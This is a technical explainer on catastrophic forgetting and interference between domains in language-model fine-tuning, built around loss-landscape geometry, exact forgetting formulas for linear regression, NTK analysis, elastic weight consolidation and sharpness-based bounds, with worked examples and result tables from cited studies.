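# Catastrophic forgetting and interference between domains in language-model fine-tuning, explained through the loss landscape

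## What forgetting and interference are, and how a loss landscape describes them

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a neural network's performance on one kind of data after training on another. A language model that has learned from general web text and then trains only on mathematics may get better at solving equations but worse at answering questions about history. The *old domain* is the data on which the model should keep performing well, and the *new domain* is the data it is now training on. *Interference* is a broader term for any harm that training on one domain does to performance on another, whether the model trains on them in turn or mixed together. Researchers in transfer learning, which uses data from one task to improve a model on another, call much the same thing *negative transfer*.

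A loss landscape helps us reason about this damage. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. It depends on the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine what the model computes. Plotting the loss for every possible setting of the parameters would give a surface whose height at each point is the loss. Each domain has its own surface over the same parameters. Training on the new domain moves the parameters downhill on that domain's surface, and forgetting is any resulting increase in height on the old domain's surface.

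According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, two papers brought the problem to wide attention. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition sums containing a one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 sums containing a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar rapid loss of well-learned items in networks that studied items one after another. People in comparable experiments forget gradually, which is why the networks' forgetting came to be called "catastrophic". French already explained it geometrically. Training on the old patterns brings the network to a point in the space of weights that suits them, and training on the new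 patterns moves it to a different point, which nothing makes suitable for the old patterns.

### How researchers measure the damage

The most direct measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on old-domain data held out from training. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use this measure for models of 20 to 150 million parameters, comparing the loss on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. For a one-billion-parameter model, they instead report the fall in average benchmark score. The two measures can give different results because a shift in the model's probabilities can change the loss without changing which benchmark questions it answers correctly.

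Either number is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model learned. A run with a tiny learning rate forgets almost nothing because it barely learns the new domain. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tune the same model under many settings and look for the lowest old-domain loss reachable at each level of new-domain loss. The curve through these points is the *learning–forgetting frontier*.

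For longer sequences of tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined *backward transfer* as accuracy on a task at the end of the sequence minus accuracy just after learning that task, averaged over all tasks but the last. They equate large negative values with catastrophic forgetting. A variant in *Beyond Static Models* (2026) measures the drop from the best score the model ever reached on the task. If a model scores 80% on a task after learning it, later rises to 85% and ends at 60%, backward transfer is −20 points and the variant gives 25 points of forgetting.

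An average score can also miss forgetting, because a model that loses 100 facts and picks up 100 others keeps the same score. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. Guessing inflates this count (two models that guess at random on two-option questions appear to show 25% forgetting), so they subtract the number of correct-to-wrong changes expected from chance. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than earlier continual-learning experiments had suggested, although some reasoning-trained models lost a good deal of cultural knowledge. Standard training pipelines do not seem to normally cause forgetting on the scale of the 1989 result.

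A network that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn its old data and often found it very quick, even when direct tests suggested total forgetting. Later work found cases where more of the knowledge was lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of forgetting in one run. A transformer was trained on two sets of invented biographies, then on new people whose answers overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that set, and then slowly eroded. The collapse came from a shift shared by the internal representations of all the old facts, and subtracting that shift eliminated the collapse. The old-domain loss rises both when facts are stored but not recalled and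 when they have eroded, so height on the loss landscape measures lost performance, even when some of the knowledge remains.

When a model trains on several domains together, there is no earlier model to compare it with, so the natural baseline is a model trained on one domain alone. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, insist on using the same training algorithm for both models, because otherwise a worse result might come from the algorithm and not from the extra data. Their *negative transfer gap* is the expected loss on the target domain when training includes the other domain's data, minus the expected loss when it doesn't. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for AI agents trained in several environments. Mixed training lowered performance by 1.3% relative to single-environment training when the environments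 were in text, and by 10.7% when the same tasks were multimodal.

### Gradients, and what moves the parameters

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

The *gradient* of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Plain gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, the *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the parameters. The *displacement* is the vector from the parameters before an update to the parameters after it, or, for a whole training run, from the initial parameters to the final ones.

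Most of the experiments in later sections start from a *base model*, which has been pretrained on a large body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example responses. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, usually computed only over the response tokens.

Many fine-tuning runs use a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a tall matrix with 16 columns and a wide one with 16 rows hold about 131,000 trainable numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Every displacement this LoRA can make to the weight matrix has rank 16 or less, so it changes the layer's output along at most 16 directions. The rank limit does not by itself keep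 the displacement short or steer it away from directions in which the old domain's loss rises sharply.

*Momentum* also changes the displacement, because the optimizer moves against a running sum of gradients instead of the current gradient alone. At each step, it shrinks the sum by a factor such as 0.9 and adds the current gradient. With a factor of 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about 35% of its original weight. If the sum is kept when the training data switch to a new domain, the first updates still include gradients from the old one. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, so its displacement can be far from parallel to the current gradient.

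### The second-order expansion

How much a move changes the loss depends on both the slope at the start and how the slope changes along the way. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss forms a steep-walled valley in that direction, and a small one means the valley floor is nearly flat.

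Write L for the old-domain loss, g for its gradient and H for its Hessian, all at the starting parameters θ, and Δ for the displacement. Now walk in a straight line from θ to θ + Δ, with t running from 0 to 1. At the start, the loss changes at the rate g·Δ. That rate itself changes at the rate ΔᵀHΔ, so after a fraction t of the walk it is about g·Δ + tΔᵀHΔ. Adding up the rate over the whole walk gives

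L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The left side is forgetting, measured as the rise in old-domain loss. The first term on the right is the slope term, and the second is the curvature term.

Suppose the displacement is one plain gradient step on the new domain, Δ = −ηn, where n is the new domain's gradient and η the learning rate. The slope term becomes −η g·n, which equals −η times the lengths of the two gradients times the cosine of the angle between them, called the *gradient alignment*. A small enough step lowers the old domain's loss if the cosine is positive and raises it if the cosine is negative, in which case the gradients are in *conflict*. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's training method uses this test and alters the update whenever the new gradient has a negative inner product with an old task's gradient.

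The curvature term for the same step, ½η²nᵀHn, grows with the square of the learning rate, while the slope term grows only in proportion to it, so a large step can raise the old domain's loss even when the gradients agree. When g·n and nᵀHn are both positive, the two terms cancel at a learning rate of 2g·n / nᵀHn. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) measures the corresponding threshold directly by trying larger and larger steps along the new domain's update until the old domain's loss rises.

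In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define transfer and interference by the sign of the inner product of two gradients, and emphasise that this alignment is the same in both directions. Measured transfer, however, often differs by direction. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of question types, each totalling 6,000 examples. On a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average question type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) by 5.3 percentage points. Replacing an average type with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

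The curvature term could produce such a result. If two tasks' gradients have an inner product of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the slope term is −0.1 in both directions. If nᵀHn is 2 for task B's loss under a step on task A, B's loss changes by −0.1 + 0.01 = −0.09. If it is 30 for A's loss under a step on B, A's loss changes by −0.1 + 0.15 = +0.05. Training on A then lowers B's loss while training on B raises A's, even though the gradient alignment is the same in both directions. These numbers are invented, and Siboni and Rostami did not test this explanation. Their runs also took many steps, and in a fixed budget each added question type displaces examples of the others.

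### At a minimum, only curvature is left

If training on the old domain has reached a minimum of its loss, g is zero and the slope term vanishes, whatever the new domain's gradient is. That leaves forgetting at approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ. Watts and colleagues use this form for base models because, they argue, long pretraining leaves only a small gradient. When g is exactly zero, the alignment is undefined, since a zero vector has no direction.

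A two-parameter example shows how much the direction of a move matters. Let the old-domain loss be ½(100x² + y²), with its minimum at x = y = 0. The Hessian has eigenvalue 100 along x and 1 along y. Moving 0.1 along x from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while moving 0.1 along y raises it by only 0.005, a hundredth as much. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so comparing gradients there would not distinguish the two moves.

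The gradients conflict as soon as the parameters leave the old domain's minimum. After the move along x, the old domain's gradient is 10 in the x direction. If the new domain's updates continue in that direction, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and their alignment is −1. In a sequence of small updates, the damage after the first step therefore appears largely as gradient conflict, even though curvature created that conflict. Whether a study attributes the damage to slope or curvature depends partly on whether it expands the loss once, from the start of the run, or again at each update.

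### Which curvature?

Papers on forgetting use "curvature" and "sharpness" for several quantities. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the usual meaning of *sharpness*, and it is 100 in the example. The average curvature is the sum of the eigenvalues (the *trace*) divided by the number of parameters, here 50.5. The *directional curvature* is ΔᵀHΔ divided by the squared length of Δ. It is 100 for the move along x and 1 for the move along y, and it is the one that enters the expansion, because at a minimum

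forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × directional curvature

Directional curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights that depend on how much of the displacement lies along each eigenvector, so it can never exceed the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness. Sharpness therefore limits the damage a move of a given length can do, but the actual damage may be far smaller.

With many parameters, the gap between the worst-case and average increase in loss becomes very wide. Suppose there are 1,000 parameters, with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The average curvature is only about 1.1, and a move of length 0.1 in a random direction raises the old-domain loss by about 0.0055, roughly a ninetieth of the worst case. If new-domain training moved the parameters at random, the sharp direction would hardly matter.

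There is evidence that training on a new task moves the weights disproportionately along directions in which the old task's loss curves sharply. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, divide the old task's curvature along an update by its average curvature to measure how strongly the update favours these directions. In small networks, mostly trained on images, this ratio was on the order of a thousand. Nearly 10% of the update lay along the sharpest 0.06% of directions, even when the old task was image classification and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. They trace the effect to weight matrices of low effective rank, which push both the old task's sharp directions and the new task's gradients into the same small subspace. Their proof covers deep linear networks, so the mechanism is plausible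 but not yet established for language models.

"Directional sharpness" means different things in different papers. Watts and colleagues use it for the directional curvature just defined. Kalra and colleagues use it for ΔᵀHΔ divided by the inner product of the update and the gradient, a ratio that indicates how large a step can be before the loss rises.

All of these quantities require a lot of computation for large models. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers compute only its product with chosen vectors. Even this computation often fails with the fast attention code that modern training relies on. Kalra and colleagues note that most studies of sharpness have used models with around 10 million parameters.

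A common substitute is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities react to parameter changes. It is calculated by sampling outputs from the model, multiplying the gradient of each output's log-probability by its own transpose, and averaging the results. For a small displacement, ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the old and new output distributions. The Fisher matrix needs only first derivatives. It equals the Hessian of the expected loss when the model's probabilities match the data, but can differ from it otherwise. The Fisher term is never negative, so it treats a change in the old domain's outputs as an increase in loss even if the change is an improvement.

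The expansion is accurate only for small moves, because it treats the Hessian as constant along the way. For the loss 1 − cos x, whose minimum at zero has curvature 1, the expansion predicts a rise of 0.005 for a move of 0.1, which is correct to within a tenth of a percent. For a move of 3 it predicts 4.5, but the true rise is 1.99. On other surfaces the expansion underestimates the rise. Fine-tuning can leave the region where the expansion is accurate, as Watts and colleagues found when they compared its predictions with the measured loss. A *basin* is the region in which the loss or a benchmark score stays nearly as good as at the centre, and it is distinct from the region where the expansion is accurate. The loss can be flat across a basin and then rise suddenly at its edge, and second derivatives at the centre don't show where that edge is.

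## Two regression tasks learned in turn, where forgetting can be calculated exactly

In linear regression, the second-order expansion gives forgetting exactly. The model predicts the number w·x for an input vector x, where w is a vector of d weights. Each task is a set of inputs with a target number for each, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Suppose some weight vector w* fits both tasks perfectly, and each task's inputs span fewer than d directions, so infinitely many weight vectors fit each task perfectly. Forgetting is then avoidable, but Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) showed in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* that plain gradient descent can still cause it, and calculated how much.

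### Training to convergence is a projection

The gradient of the squared error on one example is the input vector multiplied by twice the error. Gradient descent on a task therefore moves the weights only along that task's inputs, never perpendicular to them, and it stops when the task fits. Of all the weight vectors that fit the task, it reaches the one closest to its starting point, since any other would require extra movement perpendicular to the inputs. Geometrically, the solutions of a task form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface, and training projects the current weights perpendicularly onto it. (With Adam's separate step sizes, this is generally no longer true.)

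The point w* lies on both tasks' surfaces. Training on a task removes the part of w − w* that lies along that task's inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so the distance to w* can never grow. The model can still get worse at the first task while moving closer to a solution of both, because training on the second task may leave w − w* with a larger component along the first task's inputs.

### One input per task

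Suppose each task has a single input of length one, u₁ for the first and u₂ for the second, with an angle φ between them. Training starts from zero weights. Let v be the unit vector perpendicular to u₁ in the plane of the two inputs, so that u₂ = (cos φ) u₁ + (sin φ) v, and let c be the component of w* along v.

Training on the first task gives the weights the right component along u₁ and leaves their component along v at zero, where it should be c. The prediction for u₂ is therefore off by c sin φ. Training on the second task removes this error by moving the weights a distance c sin φ along u₂. The move changes the prediction for u₁, which was exactly right, by c sin φ cos φ. The squared error on the first task becomes

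cos²φ · sin²φ · c²

The sine measures how much of the second task the model still has to learn, and the cosine measures how much of the resulting move lies along the first input, u₁. Forgetting is small when the inputs are nearly identical, because little is left to learn, and also when they are nearly perpendicular, because even a long move hardly affects the first prediction. It peaks at 45°, where the move is fairly long and much of it lies along u₁.

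The expansion gives the same answer. When the second task begins, the first task's gradient is zero, so all the damage comes from the curvature term. The first task's Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, along u₁, and the directional curvature along u₂ is 2cos²φ. Half the squared distance times the directional curvature is ½ × c² sin²φ × 2cos²φ, which is the formula above. With c = 1:

| Angle φ | Squared distance moved | Directional curvature | Forgetting | Gradient alignment during the second task |
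|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 0 | undefined |
| 10° | 0.03 | 1.94 | 0.03 | −0.98 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.71 |
| 80° | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Neither distance nor directional curvature predicts forgetting on its own. Sharpness does not help either, since it is 2 at every angle. As in the earlier two-parameter example, the two tasks' gradients conflict once the weights leave the first task's minimum. Here their cosine stays at −cos φ until the second task fits. At 10° the gradients point in nearly opposite directions even though forgetting is small, because the cosine does not measure the gradients' lengths or how far the weights move.

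If training stops halfway along the move, the second task's loss has fallen by 75%, while the first task has suffered only 25% of the damage it would suffer by the end. The learning–forgetting frontier in this example is therefore curved, and the last bit of progress on the new task causes the most forgetting per unit of improvement.

### Several inputs, and tasks that repeat

For tasks with many inputs, a set of *principal angles* replaces φ. The smallest is the angle between the two closest directions, taking one from the span of each task's inputs. The next is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. Evron and colleagues proved that the second task causes no forgetting, whatever the targets, if and only if every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

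As training alternates between the two tasks, the angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks towards zero. In the one-input example, the squared error on the first task after n turns on each is (cos²φ)²ⁿ⁻¹ · sin²φ · c². With c = 1, forgetting at 45° falls from 0.25 after one turn on each task to about one millionth after ten, while at 10° it falls only from 0.029 to 0.017. Nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each projection removes only a small part of the remaining error.

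All this assumes that one weight vector fits both tasks. If two tasks share an input but have different targets y₁ and y₂, the angle is 0° and forgetting is (y₁ − y₂)². Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, studied this kind of contradiction in simulated electrical circuits with trainable conductances. The second task kept the inputs of the first and changed the required output voltages. Forgetting grew steadily as the new targets approached a reversal of the old ones, with no peak at intermediate similarity. It had a correlation of 0.945 with the squared difference between the targets and −0.691 with the initial gradient alignment. Similar inputs can have compatible or contradictory targets, so task similarity has no single relation to forgetting.

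### Long sequences, and the order of tasks

For longer sequences, Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average squared error over the tasks seen so far. They assume that all tasks share a solution w* of length at most 1, that no data matrix increases a vector's length, and that training starts from zero and runs to convergence on each task. Under these assumptions, forgetting can never exceed 1.

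If the model sees each task once in an arbitrary order, forgetting can come as close to 1 as one likes. The worst case is a sequence in which each task differs only slightly from the last. In a two-dimensional example, each task's solutions form a line through w*, and the line rotates by 0.9° from one task to the next. Each projection shortens the remaining error by only about 0.01%. After 100 rotations, the error has turned by 90° and points along the first task's input, with its length almost unchanged. The squared error on the first task is then about 0.98. If the model had gone straight from the first task to the last, it would have forgotten nothing, because their inputs are perpendicular. To bring the average over all tasks close to 1 as well, the construction places most of the tasks near the start of the rotation.

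Repeating the tasks rules out this outcome in the long run. For T ≥ 3 tasks in a fixed cycle, after k training runs in total (k > T²), worst-case forgetting is at least T²/(24ek), where e ≈ 2.718. It is at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k), where r is the largest number of independent input directions in any task. These guarantees take a long time to become useful, since with ten tasks, T²/√k drops below 1 only after 10,000 training runs, or 1,000 full cycles. Later work has tightened the analysis of cyclic orders.

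If each task is instead drawn at random from the collection, expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where d is the number of weights and r̄ is the average number of independent directions per task. This bound does not depend on the number of tasks in the collection. For a model with a billion weights and tasks that each cover a few thousand directions, the bound is too loose to be useful until k reaches the billions.

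*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on d by treating the same projection as a gradient step. It proved that fitting a task to convergence is equivalent to a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. One suitable loss is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution surface. Its gradient points away from the nearest solution, so a step with learning rate 1 lands on that solution. A series of training runs is then a single run of stochastic gradient descent, with one task per step. This gave a bound on forgetting proportional to k^(−1/4) for random orders, whatever the dimension, and one proportional to T^(−1/4) when the model sees each of T tasks only once in a shuffled order. If the sequence is long enough, shuffling is therefore enough to prevent the near-total forgetting of the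 rotating sequence.

Faster rates followed in 2026, partly from research on the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving linear equations one at a time. Each step of the method makes the same projection as training on a task with one input. Dereziński and Dong (2026) improved the rate for random orders to k^(−3/4) in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*. AI models then found the optimal rate, 1/k, as Dereziński and Dong (2026) describe in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*. In October, Schliserman and Koren (2026) gave a simpler proof with an explicit constant in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. Under the assumptions above, expected forgetting, measured as half the squared error, is at most 10/k, or 0.01 after 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, for a model of any size.

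Fine-tuning a language model is usually more like the two-task case, since the model trains on one new domain after the old one and doesn't go back. The bounds for long random sequences are of little use for a single switch like this, where the angles matter more.

### From linear models to wide networks

If a neural network is sufficiently wide and suitably set up, training changes its parameters so little that its output stays approximately linear in them. The gradient of the output (not the loss) with respect to the parameters then acts as the input vector of a linear model. The *neural tangent kernel* is the table of inner products between these gradient vectors for all pairs of examples. If the vectors stay fixed during training, the geometry of projections still applies, with angles between gradient vectors replacing angles between inputs.

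Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derived an exact formula for forgetting in this setting. They measure it as the summed squared change in the network's predictions on the old task. The change is a product of three factors:

- how strongly the old task's predictions depend on each of its principal directions;
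- an *overlap matrix*, whose singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks;
- the error still to be learned on the new task, rescaled along the new task's own directions.

In the one-input example, the three factors are 1, cos φ and c sin φ, which gives the earlier result. With several new tasks, the changes add up before being squared, so a later task can cancel damage from an earlier one.

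Doan and colleagues concluded from a simpler upper bound that forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned. The bound uses only the largest cosine in the overlap matrix. In a counterexample from Evron and colleagues, the second task contains the first task's only input plus a perpendicular one. The largest cosine is 1, so the bound indicates a risk of forgetting. But the model forgets nothing, because overlap causes damage only where the new task still has an error to correct, and the model has nothing left to learn along the shared input.

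The formula also suggests a remedy, *orthogonal gradient descent*, which stores gradient vectors from old tasks and removes any component along them from each new update. In the one-input example, this forces the weights to move along v. Fitting the second task then causes no forgetting, but the weights must move a distance c instead of c sin φ, which is almost six times as far when φ is 10°. Doan and colleagues tested the method on small image networks. On Rotated MNIST, where each task shows handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, it cut average forgetting from 29.6 to 16.5 percentage points, and a version that stores the old tasks' main directions cut it to 11.7.

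Some of the remaining forgetting probably comes from stored gradient vectors that have gone out of date. A competing method that recomputes gradients from saved examples did better on Rotated MNIST, with 9.9 points of forgetting. It did much worse on Split CIFAR, a sequence of photograph-classification tasks, with 31.4 points compared with 5.4 for the version storing main directions. The kernel kept changing on the digit tasks but barely changed after the first photograph task, which fits this explanation, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

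Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, tested directly what happens when the gradient vectors change. They trained image networks with a setting that ranges from near 0, where the network's internal features stay almost fixed ("lazy" training), to 1, where they change substantially ("rich" training). When the networks learned all image classes together, more feature change lowered the test error. When they learned the classes in sequence, final accuracy was best at a setting of about 0.1, and forgetting rose sharply at higher settings. Making the networks wider reduced forgetting only if it also made training lazier, so a model's size alone does not justify relying on fixed-feature theory. Long training and high learning rates also make the features change.

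With fixed features and a squared-error loss, the old task's Hessian is constant, so the second-order expansion is exact. If the features change, the expansion is only an approximation.

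## Image-classification sequences, elastic weight consolidation and the curvature bound

Researchers have built methods on the second-order expansion even for networks whose features change. They developed most of these methods on small image classifiers that learn several tasks in turn, and the language-model studies in later sections grew out of that work. The usual task sequences are artificial. In Permuted MNIST, every task contains the same handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Rotated MNIST rotates the digits instead, and Split CIFAR-100 divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each.

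### Elastic weight consolidation

In 2002 French and Chater used a quadratic approximation of the old task's loss to reduce forgetting, but their method was slow and limited to small models. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, made the idea cheap enough for larger ones. Their method, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), has three steps:

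1. Train on the old task until the parameters reach a good solution, θ*.
2. Estimate how sensitive the model's outputs on the old task are to each parameter. For parameter i, this is Fᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix: the average squared derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to that parameter.
3. Train on the new task with a penalty added to its loss, so that the quantity to minimise is L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

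The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer where the Fisher value is larger. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. After the second step, training no longer needs the old data.

The EWC penalty follows from the second-order expansion of L_old. Ideally, training would minimise L_old + L_new, but L_old can't be computed without the old data, so it has to be approximated. Near its minimum θ*, it rises by approximately ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ = θ − θ* and H is the Hessian. Replacing H with the Fisher matrix and keeping only the diagonal gives ½ΣFᵢΔᵢ², which is the EWC penalty with λ = 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues reach the same formula through Bayes' rule. They use the probability distribution over parameters given the old data as the prior for the new task, and approximate it with a Gaussian centred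 on θ*.

Keeping only the diagonal discards all interactions between parameters. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights, and each weight has a Fisher value of 1, so all four entries of the full matrix are 1. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, and the full penalty is zero. Raising both by 0.1 changes the output, and the full penalty is 0.02. The diagonal penalty is 0.01 in both cases, so it penalizes the harmless move as much as the harmful one. Some later work keeps other parts of the matrix. For example, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a rank-1 approximation for image generators.

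### How well it works

On Permuted MNIST, a network with plain training forgot earlier permutations as it learned new ones. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) also found that Fisher weighting worked much better than equal weighting on CIFAR-100. In a replication that shares the original's title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) found that EWC reduced forgetting on both Permuted and Rotated MNIST, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

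Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. Agents trained without EWC had a total score below 1, while those trained with it learned several games but scored lower than ten separately trained networks.

To find out why, the team added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than equal noise on all weights, so the values do carry some information about which weights matter. But noise restricted to weights estimated to have no effect on the output did just as much damage as noise that merely favoured low values. The missing off-diagonal entries probably don't explain this, because if a diagonal entry of a Fisher matrix is zero, the rest of its row and column must be zero too. More likely, the noise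 was too large for a local approximation to hold, or the estimate missed situations in which those weights matter.

How researchers calculate the Fisher values also affects the results. The exact version averages over every possible label for each input, weighting each label by the probability the model gives it. A common shortcut, the *empirical Fisher*, uses only the correct label. For a two-way classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the squared derivative with respect to the model's raw score is 0.0099 in the exact version and 0.0001 in the shortcut. This is one reason a value of λ that works in one implementation can be far too small in another.

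Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the Fisher information for EWC on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. Average accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher, and 69.5% without EWC. Computing the exact Fisher from only 500 old images per task still gave 84.6%, so using fewer images lowered accuracy less than using the empirical Fisher did.

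The exact calculation is impractical for a language model, which may have 100,000 possible next tokens at every position. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) instead estimates Fisher values from the ordinary next-token loss on training sequences, and adds the values from successive tasks into one running total so that memory use doesn't grow. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) chooses documents by using the Fisher matrix to measure how much each document's gradient lies along directions to which the pretrained model is sensitive. In experiments by Watts and colleagues, EWC achieved a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting when combined with flatter pretraining.

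### A bound from sharpness and distance

EWC leaves the old task's minimum as it is and restricts later movement. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, asked whether ordinary training choices could produce a minimum that is less fragile in the first place. At a minimum, forgetting is approximately half the squared distance moved times the directional curvature. Directional curvature never exceeds the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, so

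forgetting ≲ ½ × λ_max × (distance moved)²

The bound suggests two ways to reduce forgetting: finding a flatter minimum for the old task, and moving less on the new one. The paper argues that three familiar settings help:

- A high learning rate tends to lead training to flatter minima, but it also lengthens each later move. The remedy is to start high and reduce the rate after each task.
- Small batches make the gradient noisier, which also favours flatter minima.
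- *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, penalises curvature with respect to the network's internal activations. It also encourages redundant features and keeps the weights small, so successive solutions lie closer together.

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on Permuted MNIST under two regimes to separate the old task's role from the new one's. The "stable" regime used dropout of 0.25, batches of 16 and a learning rate that fell to 40% of its value after each task. The "plastic" regime used batches of 256, with no dropout or learning-rate decay. The last column below applies the bound to their measurements.

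| Old task | New task | Forgetting | Sharpness | Distance moved | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 | 2.19 | 73.1 | 5,850 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 | 2.21 | 174.4 | 33,600 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 | 7.72 | 74.7 | 21,500 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 | 7.73 | 178.4 | 123,000 |

The old task's regime determined the sharpness, and the new task's regime determined the distance. Both mattered, but the old task's regime mattered more.

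In a harder test, networks learned 20 tasks with one pass through each task's data. The table shows average final accuracy in percent, with average forgetting in percentage points in brackets. The *replay* method mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training. Here it stores one example per class per task.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
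| Plain training | 44.4 (53) | 46.3 (52) | 40.4 (31) |
| EWC | 70.7 (23) | 48.5 (48) | 42.7 (28) |
| Replay | 72.4 (16) | 69.2 (21) | 46.9 (21) |
| Stable regime | 80.1 (9) | 70.8 (10) | 59.9 (8) |
| Joint training | 86.5 | 87.3 | 64.8 |

The stable regime beat EWC on all three sequences without storing any data or computing Fisher values. The baseline already used batches of 10, so smaller batches can't explain the gain here. It must come from dropout and the learning-rate schedule, though the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

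EWC helped a lot on Permuted MNIST and very little on the other two. This may be because unrelated permutations leave more weights free. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that strongly different permutations relied on different weights in the early layers, and rotated digits probably share more of them. But the comparison covered only three values of λ, so EWC might have done better with more tuning. Combining EWC with a stable regime raised its accuracy on Rotated MNIST from 48.5% to 61.4%, still below the 70.8% that the stable regime reached alone.

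### Why the bound is so loose

A classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of 2.3, so a bound in the thousands rules out almost nothing. The bound also ranks the two mixed cases incorrectly. It is higher for a stable old task followed by a plastic new one, but the reverse sequence caused 2.6 times as much forgetting.

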